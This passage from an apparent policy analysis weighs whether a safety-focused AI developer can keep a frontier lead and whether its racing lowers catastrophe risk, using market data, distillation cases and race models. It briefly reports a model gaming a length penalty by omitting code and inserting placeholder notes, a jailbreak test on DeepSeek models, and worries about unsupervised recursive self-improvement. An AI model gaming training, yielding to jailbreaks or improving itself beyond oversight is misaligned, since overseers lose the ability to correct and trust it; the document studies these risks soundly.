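So far, this conflict seems to have delayed incumbents without stopping them. Google released Bard in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, and began putting AI summaries above its American search results in May 2024. Its search advertising income rose that year from about $175 billion to $198 billion. Microsoft has gone further, offering Anthropic's models in its own Office assistant since September 2025. An incumbent's worry about its old business may give a pioneer a useful lead of a year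 or two, but not a lasting one.

### What professional buyers pay for

A small difference in quality can be worth a lot when mistakes are expensive. Suppose a cheap model completes a programming task for $1 and succeeds 80% of the time, while a better one costs $5 and succeeds 90% of the time. Each failure takes an engineer an hour to fix, at $100. Including repairs, the cheap model costs $21 per task on average ($1 plus a 20% chance of losing $100), and the better one costs $15. If a failure cost only $2 to fix, as it might in sorting customer emails, the cheap model would cost $1.40 per task and the better one $5.20.

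Usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, fits this reasoning. *State of AI* (2026) found that total demand responded only weakly to price. Cheap models were popular for hobby projects and routine automated jobs, but expensive ones such as Claude Sonnet were still heavily used. Companies whose work depended on the results seemed willing to pay for quality or for a supplier they trusted.

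Prices suggest the same thing, although the size of the premium is hard to measure. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) scored 318 models in March 2026 on the quality they offered for their price, with the best value set at 1. OpenAI's models scored 0.12 and Anthropic's 0.04. Taken literally, Anthropic charged about 25 times what the same quality should have cost. But the two models that set the standard were extremely cheap models from Liquid. A buyer can't get the work of one excellent model by buying 25 mediocre ones, so the low scores mostly show that customers weren't paying in proportion to quality.

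Buyers who pay for the best model will also leave when another company offers a better one. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) followed OpenRouter customers after the release of three new models, one from Anthropic and two from Google. Demand for each model settled within a few weeks, and users of the same app often relied on several models at once. The study did not explain why demand for some models persisted even though switching looked easy. One possibility is that models differ in ways that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, do not measure.

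Anthropic's revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which was a slowdown for the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown largely to a period of weaker model quality. Users had disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned claims that demand dips in the summer, so the slowdown is at best suggestive evidence that revenue growth depends on model quality.

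Leads in AI can also be short. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Just over four months later, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a model with similar scores in mathematics and programming and let anyone download it. A company whose customers pay for quality has to outdo its competitors' models again every few months.

### Several shops, and the problem of copying

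Netscape struggled because one company controlled the desktop. A developer that sells AI to businesses has more choice of distributors. Since November 2025, companies have been able to buy Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also develop their own models. If one of them stopped selling Claude, it would risk sending customers to the other two. This competition limits how badly any one of them can treat Claude's developer.

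This works less well for consumers, because Apple and Google control most phones. Cloud companies can also learn what customers like about a model they resell, which is the danger Teece saw in such partnerships. Selling a model also exposes it to copying. A developer can keep the model's weights secret, but customers see its answers, and a rival can train its own model on those answers.

Copying of this kind is called distillation, and it can be very cheap. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples of good responses, then trained a small version of Meta's Llama on them. The project cost less than $600. In a brief comparison, people liked the new model's answers about as much as the OpenAI model's.

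People are easily impressed by a confident style, however. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained several models on ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters thought the imitations were competitive with ChatGPT. More specific tests showed that the models had copied its style but closed little of the gap in factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, except on tasks well covered by the copied examples.

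In January 2025 DeepSeek used distillation, training small existing models on about 800,000 examples, most of them step-by-step solutions from its own R1 model. One of the resulting models outscored OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and programming tests. OpenAI said at the time that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its outputs. It had already hidden o1's full reasoning from customers, partly for competitive reasons. Hiding the reasoning makes copying harder. Distillation also can't start until a developer has access to the original model, so one that relies on it alone will stay somewhat behind.

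### Better methods against more compute

Google can afford more computing power than Anthropic or OpenAI can buy with their own income. This would matter less if better training methods could make up the difference, since a developer that needs a third of the compute to reach a given result can match a rival with three times as much.

Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argued that better algorithms account for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. He reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders had typically overestimated the number. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

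Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, and published the article within weeks of the company's stock market listing. The claim that clever methods can beat big budgets suits a company that competes with Google. But publishing the figures also had a competitive downside, which Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, acknowledged in remarks covered by IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He supported lowering the threshold for regulation to 10²⁵ operations, which would cover more Claude models. He thought Anthropic trained its models more efficiently than its competitors did, but admitted that he could not see their data.

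Vladimir Nesov, a commenter quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), said that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, the company still needed a great deal of compute for its strongest products.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explained that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a new design saves about 10% in a small run but makes training four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. The firm with the most compute would then gain the most from a new method, once it had learned how the method works.

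Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI trends, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That spending was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Better methods may have helped Anthropic reach the frontier with less spending, but its managers are clearly not relying on them to stay there.

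Efficient training also helps the developers behind the leader. If 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a frontier model, more companies can afford to build one.

### Models that help to build their successors

The most ambitious argument for a lasting lead is that the best model will speed up research on the next one. A developer slightly ahead would then improve faster than its rivals and extend its lead. Researchers call the end point of this process recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic made "closing the loop" in this way the core of its business plan in its October 2026 prospectus, and warned investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed.

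Anthropic has not yet fully automated AI development. It reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Progress may not have sped up as much, because a researcher can write many programs that lead nowhere.

An outside assessment by METR came closer to measuring progress itself. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. The details are hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests its managers think rivals could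 copy at least part of what makes it fast.

METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that researchers also need computers on which to test their ideas, and that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy more of them. He used a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

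Labour here includes work done by AI. With compute fixed, labour would have to grow to about 3.5 times its current level to double the speed of progress (3.5^0.55 ≈ 2). If compute doubles as well, doubling the labour is enough. After allowing for the growth in Anthropic's research compute, Tadepalli put AI's share of the speed-up at under half. The exact share depends on the model, but the objection matters for the contest with incumbents because, if much of the speed-up comes from compute, Google can buy compute too.

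Even if AI speeds up AI research, the resulting feedback loop might not shut rivals out. If one developer is six months behind another on the same path, and AI abilities rise by 10 points in one half-year and 20 in the next, the gap between their models grows from 10 points to 20 while the follower stays six months behind. But the follower also uses AI in its research, and it can buy the leader's latest model for that purpose unless the leader withholds it. Withholding the model would help protect the lead, but the leader would lose sales.

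This strategy creates a tension for a company founded to reduce AI's dangers, because the feedback loop that offers its best hope of a lasting lead is also one of the developments it most fears. Kaplan wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", and Anthropic says that full self-improvement could increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

### When cheap imitation hurts

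The price of a given level of AI ability falls steeply soon after a company reaches it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarised research for Epoch AI on the lowest cost of reaching a given score in five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost had fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could answer 75% of the questions in a difficult science exam for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

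The price of a given level of performance falls by an average of 66% per quarter when that level is new, and by about half that two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may be able to charge a premium for a new ability, but only briefly. A company that stopped improving its models would soon have nothing distinctive to sell. Open models, which anyone can download, add to the pressure. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

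But a pioneer doesn't have to stand still. Suppose a developer spends $4 billion on each new model, earns $1 billion a month from it after running costs, and replaces it every six months. Cheap copies appear just as the replacement comes out. The developer has already earned $6 billion, and its customers move on to the new model, so the copies take sales only from a product it was about to retire. Now suppose that half the customers decide the old model is good enough and switch to the copies. The next model earns only $3 billion and loses money. Cheap imitation does the damage when buyers stop paying for the newest model. (A rival that matches the newest model itself after three months could do just as much harm, but that is a problem of short leads.)

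In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) similarly argues that open models are less of a threat than they seem, because the leading companies' products get better and also cheaper at any given level of ability. The science exam is a good example, since OpenAI made both the expensive model and the cheap one.

Whether buyers are still paying for the newest model is harder to establish. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied the listed prices of text and programming models per token, the small chunk of text by which developers usually charge. After adjusting for quality, prices fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Most individual models barely changed in price. Nearly all the decline came from new models that were better than the old ones and cost about the same. From January to July 2026 there was no clear decline at all. This is roughly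 what one would expect if customers kept moving to better models without demanding a discount. (Zhu's figures fall more slowly than Epoch AI's largely because he looked at the whole range of models on sale, whereas Epoch AI followed the cheapest way to reach a fixed score.)

Listed prices leave out private discounts, though, and the prices companies actually paid moved differently. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that the effective price of tokens fell 41% between March and September 2026 among businesses tracked by Ramp, which handles company spending. These businesses may have negotiated better deals or moved simple work to cheaper models. Either would weaken a pioneer's ability to charge more, but the average price can fall even while some customers still buy the best model for their hardest work.

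Whether a lead in AI lasts depends largely on what customers use the models for. A shop that uses AI to translate product descriptions will eventually get translations it can't fault, and should then buy the cheapest model that produces them. A company looking for security flaws in its software will still have reason to buy the best model, because an attacker with a better one might find a flaw it missed.

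## The case for staying at the frontier to influence the industry

People who want a safety-focused developer at the frontier care less about its sales than about what it could do there to make AI less dangerous. Some of these goals require more success than others. A researcher studying how models deceive people needs a strong model, but not the strongest. But a company that wants to build the most powerful systems itself, because it distrusts others who might, has to build them first.

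Anthropic's 2023 essay on its core views was mostly about research. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on that essay, Matuschak complained that it did not discuss whether other laboratories would pay attention to the company's safety work, or how the company would deal with governments. Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky have since tried to fill that gap. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, set out his reasons in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He is married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company, and he told listeners that he was not a neutral party.

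### Research on strong models

Anthropic's founders doubted that research on small models would be enough. They wanted to see how safety methods change as models grow, and they wanted an organisation that knew how to put new safety research into products quickly.

Anthropic admitted that it faced a "difficult trade-off". Safety research that needs frontier models could speed up the technology it is supposed to make safe, but careful researchers who stay well behind the frontier will be studying problems that no longer apply to the newest models. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* supports the case for working with frontier models, reporting that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models.

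Amodei gave an example of what developers learn from real products in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Models used to give answers that were too long. If a developer crudely penalises long answers in training, the model may start leaving out parts of the code it writes and inserting a note that the rest goes there. Amodei sees this difficulty in steering models as an early version of the problem of controlling far more powerful ones, and as good practice for it.

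How useful the research is depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, which Anthropic said it did not know. If existing methods are nearly good enough, a safety-focused developer makes little difference to the risk of catastrophe. If the problem is hard but solvable, the developer's main contribution is to find better methods and spread them. If nobody can make very advanced AI safe, the developer's job is to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm". People might take that warning more seriously from an AI company than from a campaigner, because the company would be arguing against its own business. Anthropic added that the hopeless case might look like the easy one until very powerful systems exist.

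Most of this work requires only deep access to strong models, including the weights and the ability to retrain them. A university or a government institute could do much of it if a developer gave it that access, and researchers can already retrain open models that are some months behind the frontier. But such groups can't easily see how millions of people use a model. Karnofsky values that information because a company can do some good by publishing it, even if no rival does the same. He mentions Clio, Anthropic's system for studying trends in how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. Market share does matter here, since a developer with few users has little to observe.

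### Example, competition and recruiting

Amodei's race to the top depends on a company showing that it can be safe without losing business. If it can, he has said, regulators, customers and recruits will give other companies reasons to follow its example.

Karnofsky's version puts more weight on the cost of safety measures. The "safety tax" is AI researchers' term for the money, time or performance that a developer gives up for safety. Suppose a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons adds 20% to the cost of running a model. A company with thin profit margins will find reasons not to use it. If a safety-focused developer cuts that added cost to 1% and keeps its product competitive with the filter on, its rivals lose their main excuse for not using one. A laboratory with no customers could invent the same filter, but it couldn't show that a company can use it and stay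 competitive.

Karnofsky's examples of measures that have spread include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer, and constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge its own answers against written principles. Both are now common. Karnofsky acknowledges that some people think these methods had little to do with safety and spread because they made models more useful. If so, rivals would probably have adopted something similar anyway, and the safety-focused developers deserve less credit. A better test is to check the historical record for whether rivals copy measures that burden them and bring in no customers.

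Recruiting puts a more general pressure on rivals. In trying to match a responsible company's appeal to recruits, they may come up with safety measures it never thought of. Conversely, Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic slowed down, its rivals would find it easier to recruit people who want to be at the frontier and win.

Hiring the best safety researchers has drawbacks, however. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith took seriously the worry that Anthropic was already hiring too many of them. They might come to think alike or become reluctant to criticise the company in public, and they might do more good at a non-profit, in government or at another AI company. He joined anyway because he thought his work on Claude's character would be more valuable there.

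A developer needs to be among the leaders, though not necessarily first, to set an example and to recruit. If Anthropic had the third-best model, a few months behind Google's, its safety filter would still show that a serious competitor could use one and remain competitive. If Anthropic were three years behind, Google could dismiss the example because Anthropic had so little to lose, and ambitious researchers would probably go elsewhere.

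By July 2025, Karnofsky believed Anthropic was both competitive and careful, but he told 80,000 Hours that "this may not last". A few years earlier, he had doubted that any company could be both, and had thought Anthropic might have to choose between dropping out of contention and behaving like everybody else.

### A voice with governments

Karnofsky sees no way to reduce the risk to a low level without government policy, because voluntary caution can't stop the companies that want to race. He thinks a frontier company can help by trying out rules on itself first. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and reports on what their models can do. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for more, including regular reports on a developer's overall level of risk and a published review by at least one independent evaluator. A company that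 already does these things can tell legislators what they cost and how long they take, which makes it harder for others to claim they can't be done.

Being among the leaders also helps a developer influence regulation, since officials who regulate frontier models will want to hear from the companies that train them. But it isn't strictly necessary, because outside evaluators such as METR can also advise governments, and they have less to gain from the outcome.

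Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a separate argument about countries. It argues that the political systems in which people build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for it, so democracies should stay ahead of China. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If Chinese developers are only just behind, the company expects developers in both countries to release models sooner with less testing, and governments to hesitate over safety rules for fear of losing. It also thinks safety talks with China would go better from a position of strength.

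This argument does require a wide lead, but the lead can belong to any American company. A lead held by Google would give American officials the same bargaining position as one held by Anthropic. The argument therefore supports having a safety-focused developer at the frontier only if that developer lengthens the national lead. It might do so by producing better models, but Anthropic also says that Chinese laboratories stay close partly through distillation. If so, each new American model gives them something else to copy. Some of the policies Anthropic recommends, such as a law against that kind of copying, would also protect its own sales.

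### Building the decisive systems

The most ambitious hope is that a safety-focused developer will build the decisive system, an AI so capable that its actions and who controls it determine much of what happens afterwards. The developer would have to be first, or very nearly first, when such a system is built. If that happens in 2029, a developer that led in 2026 but has since fallen to third might get no help from its earlier lead.

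The case for staying at the frontier holds only if the danger of AI depends on who builds it. Amodei defended that premise in his November 2026 essay, rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that whether criminals can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. He also argued that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well anyone can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

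Critics have accused Amodei of thinking that only he can build AI safely, a charge he called an "outrageous lie" in an interview reported by Fortune (2025). The argument for staying at the frontier requires only that the safety-focused developer's system would be less dangerous than the one that would otherwise have come first.

Developers seem to differ in how well they prevent misuse. Anthropic cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which researchers used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards. A model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Because this compares DeepSeek with American models as a group, the result doesn't show whether Anthropic is safer than Google, or whether any of these companies could control a system much more capable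 than today's.

Carlsmith puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic could well be the company that causes the catastrophe. He knows of no developer with an adequate plan for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Amodei is more hopeful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

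OpenAI's founders considered letting another developer build the decisive system. The company's Charter commits it to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it, typically once the rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The founders worried that a race in the last stage would leave no time for precautions. Overtaking an equally careful company makes nobody safer, and trying to may make both companies less careful.

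The promise would have been hard to carry out because OpenAI would have had to judge that a rival was close to success and careful enough to deserve help, just when its staff and investors had the most to lose by agreeing. Altman's April statement, *Our principles* (2026), leaves the promise out, but he still expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

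### If others would build it anyway

Carlsmith finds only one viable justification for building superintelligence with today's knowledge of safety, which is that someone else may build it anyway. He does not think the medical and economic benefits justify it, and he writes that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would allow Anthropic or any other company to try.

In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) compares AI development to a race in which every player wants to get ahead, but anyone who moves too fast can set off a mine big enough to endanger them all. A player who moves too slowly lets a less cautious one take the lead.

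Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the prisoner's dilemma, which many people use to describe AI, explains almost nothing about it. In that description, every company would like to go slower but none dares to do it alone, so a company that races is part of the problem. Karnofsky said that too many of the people building AI either don't believe in the dangers or don't mind them, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He guessed that if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly. He would welcome a slower pace, but expected the overall effect to be bad because the people left building AI would be the ones who worried least.

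Rob Wiblin, his interviewer, pointed out that this might not have been true earlier. In 2019 the main contenders were OpenAI and DeepMind, and the leaders of both were worried about AGI. If one had slowed down, the other might have too. Karnofsky agreed that a withdrawal ten years earlier would have had a bigger effect, though still a moderate one. He also thought the extra time would have been worth less, because people were doing little with the time they had. His concession is significant because the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic decided to enter in those years, when the field was small. The argument that others will build it anyway supports that decision less well than it supports staying in the race now that it is crowded.

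Karnofsky also said that it would greatly surprise him if Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg secretly wanted to slow down. Fourteen months later, Musk and Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on pacing, and *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the idea was gaining support among the heads of large AI companies. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that in November Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Praising a slowdown doesn't commit anyone to it, and one company's delay is a modest step. Still, the rivals look less uniformly eager to race than Karnofsky supposed, which makes an agreement to slow down more plausible and somewhat weakens the argument that "they would do it anyway".

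An agreement to slow or pause frontier development would need a way to check that everyone was keeping to it. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that carried on in secret could take the lead. Anthropic argued that if one company paused by itself, this would do little more than change which company was in front.

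Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees with Amodei's view that a pause is both "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wants developers to pause their research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to seek an international deal. He would have them resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely, so part of their disagreement is about how hard safety is.

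### When entry lowers the risk

A little algebra shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose somebody is going to build a decisive AI system, and let:

- *r* be the risk of catastrophe if another developer builds it
- *s* be the risk if the safety-focused developer builds it
- *q* be the chance that the safety-focused developer is the one that does
- *d* be the amount by which its influence lowers the risk from its rivals' systems
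- *a* be the risk it adds through acceleration

If the safety-focused developer stays out, the risk is simply *r*. If it enters, the risk is *qs* + (1 − *q*)(*r* − *d*) + *a*. The second figure is smaller when

*q*(*r* − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*d* > *a*

Entering the frontier is worthwhile if two benefits together outweigh the harm from accelerating AI development. The first is building the decisive system in place of someone more dangerous. The second is influencing whoever else builds it, through published research, example, recruiting or the law.

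Nobody knows the real values, so the numbers below are invented. In every case *r* is 0.20 and *s* is 0.10, so the safety-focused developer's system would be half as dangerous as a rival's.

| Invented case | *q* | *d* | *a* | Benefit | Total risk with entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong position | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.040 | 19.0% |
| Loses its position and its influence | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.010 | 22.0% |
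| Loses its position, keeps its influence | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.024 | 20.6% |
| Loses both, but adds little acceleration | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 19.5% |

In the first case, the benefit is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.040, which is more than the added risk of 0.03, so entry cuts the total risk from 20% to 19%. If a larger firm then overtakes the developer, so that *q* falls to 0.05 and *d* to 0.005, the benefit drops to about 0.010 and entry raises the total risk to about 22%.

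But losing customers reduces *d* only if influence depends on market share. Rivals can keep using a published safety technique after its inventor goes bankrupt, and a law stays in force. If *d* is still 0.02, the benefit is 0.024. That is not quite enough in this example, because the developer is now also much less likely to build the decisive system itself. To make up for that, its influence would have to lower rivals' risk by about 0.026.

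Karnofsky's claim that others would race at nearly the same speed implies that *a* is small. If *a* is only 0.005, even a developer with little chance of winning and little influence does slightly more good than harm. The relevant *a* also differs between founding a company and keeping it going. A developer that has been at the frontier for years can't undo the acceleration it has already caused, so it should count only what it will add. Closing Anthropic now could therefore be a mistake even if founding it was one too.

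The formula assumes that somebody would build the system anyway, and the result is very sensitive to this assumption. Suppose there were a 10% chance that nobody would ever build it without the safety-focused developer, and that the developer's entry made building it certain. The risk without entry would then be 0.9 × 20% = 18%, which is lower than the 19% risk of entry in the table's "strong position" case.

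All five values can change, so a developer that was right to enter may later be wrong to stay. Carlsmith thinks there may come a point when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if nobody else does, and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away. He is less confident than he would like to be that it would do so, given the commercial pressure to carry on.

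## The case that racing for influence defeats itself

Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may one day have to leave the race. Some critics think its founders should never have entered the race. They say the damage began before Anthropic existed, when several of the founders worked at OpenAI.

### What the founders did at OpenAI

The journalist Karen Hao writes in her history of OpenAI that in 2017 one of Dario Amodei's teams was developing a way to train AI from human feedback, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. Amodei wanted to use the method to teach AI about human values. For that he needed a language model that could hold a real conversation, and OpenAI's first one, GPT-1, couldn't.

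Amodei's team at OpenAI helped build bigger models. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when most researchers considered a few dozen chips enough for a large training run. Some colleagues wanted to go more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the bigger model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, which would give careful people a lead and time to use it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

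OpenAI let outside developers use GPT-3 from June 2020. In response, DeepMind put more resources into language models, and researchers at Google and Meta asked their managers to do the same. Amodei and three other future founders of Anthropic had published the scaling laws that January, so any company with enough money could estimate what a bigger model would achieve. OpenAI later used the method from the human-feedback research to make ChatGPT helpful enough for a mass market.

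Hao's account also shows that most executives did little at first. Google's and Meta's leaders turned their researchers down, and Chinese companies treated large models as a sideline. They changed course only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Hao concludes that before then no other company was ready to spend as freely on scaling as OpenAI, and some critics guess that without OpenAI, such a product would have arrived at least a few years later. Amodei and his colleagues had left OpenAI nearly two years before the release, though ChatGPT was built on their work. Hao has also reported that OpenAI's managers hurried ChatGPT out after hearing rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, Anthropic sped up the race while it was keeping its own model off the market.

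Defenders reply that others were close behind. Google researchers invented the transformer, and in 2018 Google released a language model larger than GPT-1. Microsoft had one with 17 billion parameters in February 2020, months before GPT-3. Computing was also getting cheaper, so an experiment that looked absurd in 2019 would have been easier to justify a few years later. This makes it unlikely that large language models would have taken another decade to appear. It is weaker evidence about when somebody would have spent billions on one, and Microsoft's model came a year after GPT-2 had demonstrated the approach.

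OpenAI's o1 leaves the same uncertainty. Many researchers were already experimenting with models that reason at length, but much more money went into them after OpenAI showed that the idea worked. DeepSeek released a similar model a few months later, which could mean that rivals were close to building one anyway, or that a follower mostly needs to see that something can be done.

Estimates of the total effect are guesses. One critic thinks it plausible that AI would arrive five to ten years later if OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all stopped, because nobody else is as good at this work. As the previous section described, Karnofsky expects little delay if the people who share his fears stay away. Critics answer that breakthroughs often come from a handful of people with unpopular ideas, so AI could be delayed if even a few of them stayed away.

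### A race that rewards cutting corners

One more competitor can also make the others less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this effect. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses its precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

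A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two fully hostile teams (*e* = 1) with *μ* = 1 don't know anyone's skill, including their own, and both start with precautions of 0.8. A team that cuts its precautions by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. The cut also makes disaster one percentage point more likely if the team wins, which happens half the time, so it loses 0.005. Because the gain exceeds the loss for both teams, both keep cutting until the two are equal, at *s* = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

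With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the added risk from the same cut lowers a team's expected payoff by just 0.002, while the cut raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. The teams keep cutting until *s* = 0.2, and the chance of disaster reaches 80%. In general, when nobody knows anyone's skill, *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

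| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Teams that are less hostile to each other take fewer risks because they lose less if a rival succeeds. A higher *μ* also makes the race safer, since skill then matters more and skimping on safety helps a team less.

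Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by how knowledge of teams' skill affects precautions in their model. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. When everyone's skill is public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. If the teams are fully hostile to each other, a leader 0.3 ahead of the second team takes precautions of 0.3. A safety-focused developer far in front could therefore be careful and still win, but one that enters just behind the leader makes the leader less careful.

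The model has no team that cares more about safety than about winning, but adding one is easy. Suppose a third team with the same range of skill joins the two hostile teams in the 50% case and always takes full precautions. It wins only about 4% of the time. The other two cut their precautions slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48, and the chance of disaster stays at about 50%. If the newcomer raced like the others, the chance of disaster would rise to 67%.

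People who favour staying at the frontier would dispute the assumptions behind this result. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but training with human feedback made language models both better behaved and more useful. In the model, teams also can't borrow one another's safety techniques, lobby a government or change their minds after seeing what a rival does, so a careful newcomer has no way to influence the others.

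### Models in which companies respond to one another

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily in the background. Once the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and a firm in the lead will at some point pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At levels in between, either pattern can be stable.

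Both firms in this model care only about themselves, so caution doesn't depend on having a safety-focused company in the race. Faster safety progress does make pacing easier to sustain, which is an argument for safety research wherever it happens. Knowing how far a rival has got also makes pacing easier to sustain, the opposite of its effect in the 2013 model. A firm that can hide its progress until release can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to break a truce. *Information Hazards in AI Races* helps explain the difference. Learning that a rival is close can push a company to take risks, but learning that the rival is too far ahead to catch can persuade the company to give up. Knowing more is dangerous mainly when a small lead decides the race.

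*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies choosing how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, over the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. When they race, each spends 50%, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would cut that spending to almost nothing, stretch the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%. If only one company makes that cut, its rivals reduce their spending from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%.

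Gan stresses that this is only 27% of what the common rule achieves, but one company out of three produced it, so it is not far below a proportionate share. Still, in the model, the company would have kept the risk slightly lower by never joining the race. The risk is 53% when only two companies race, slightly higher when a third joins and then almost stops its research, and 75% when the third joins and races.

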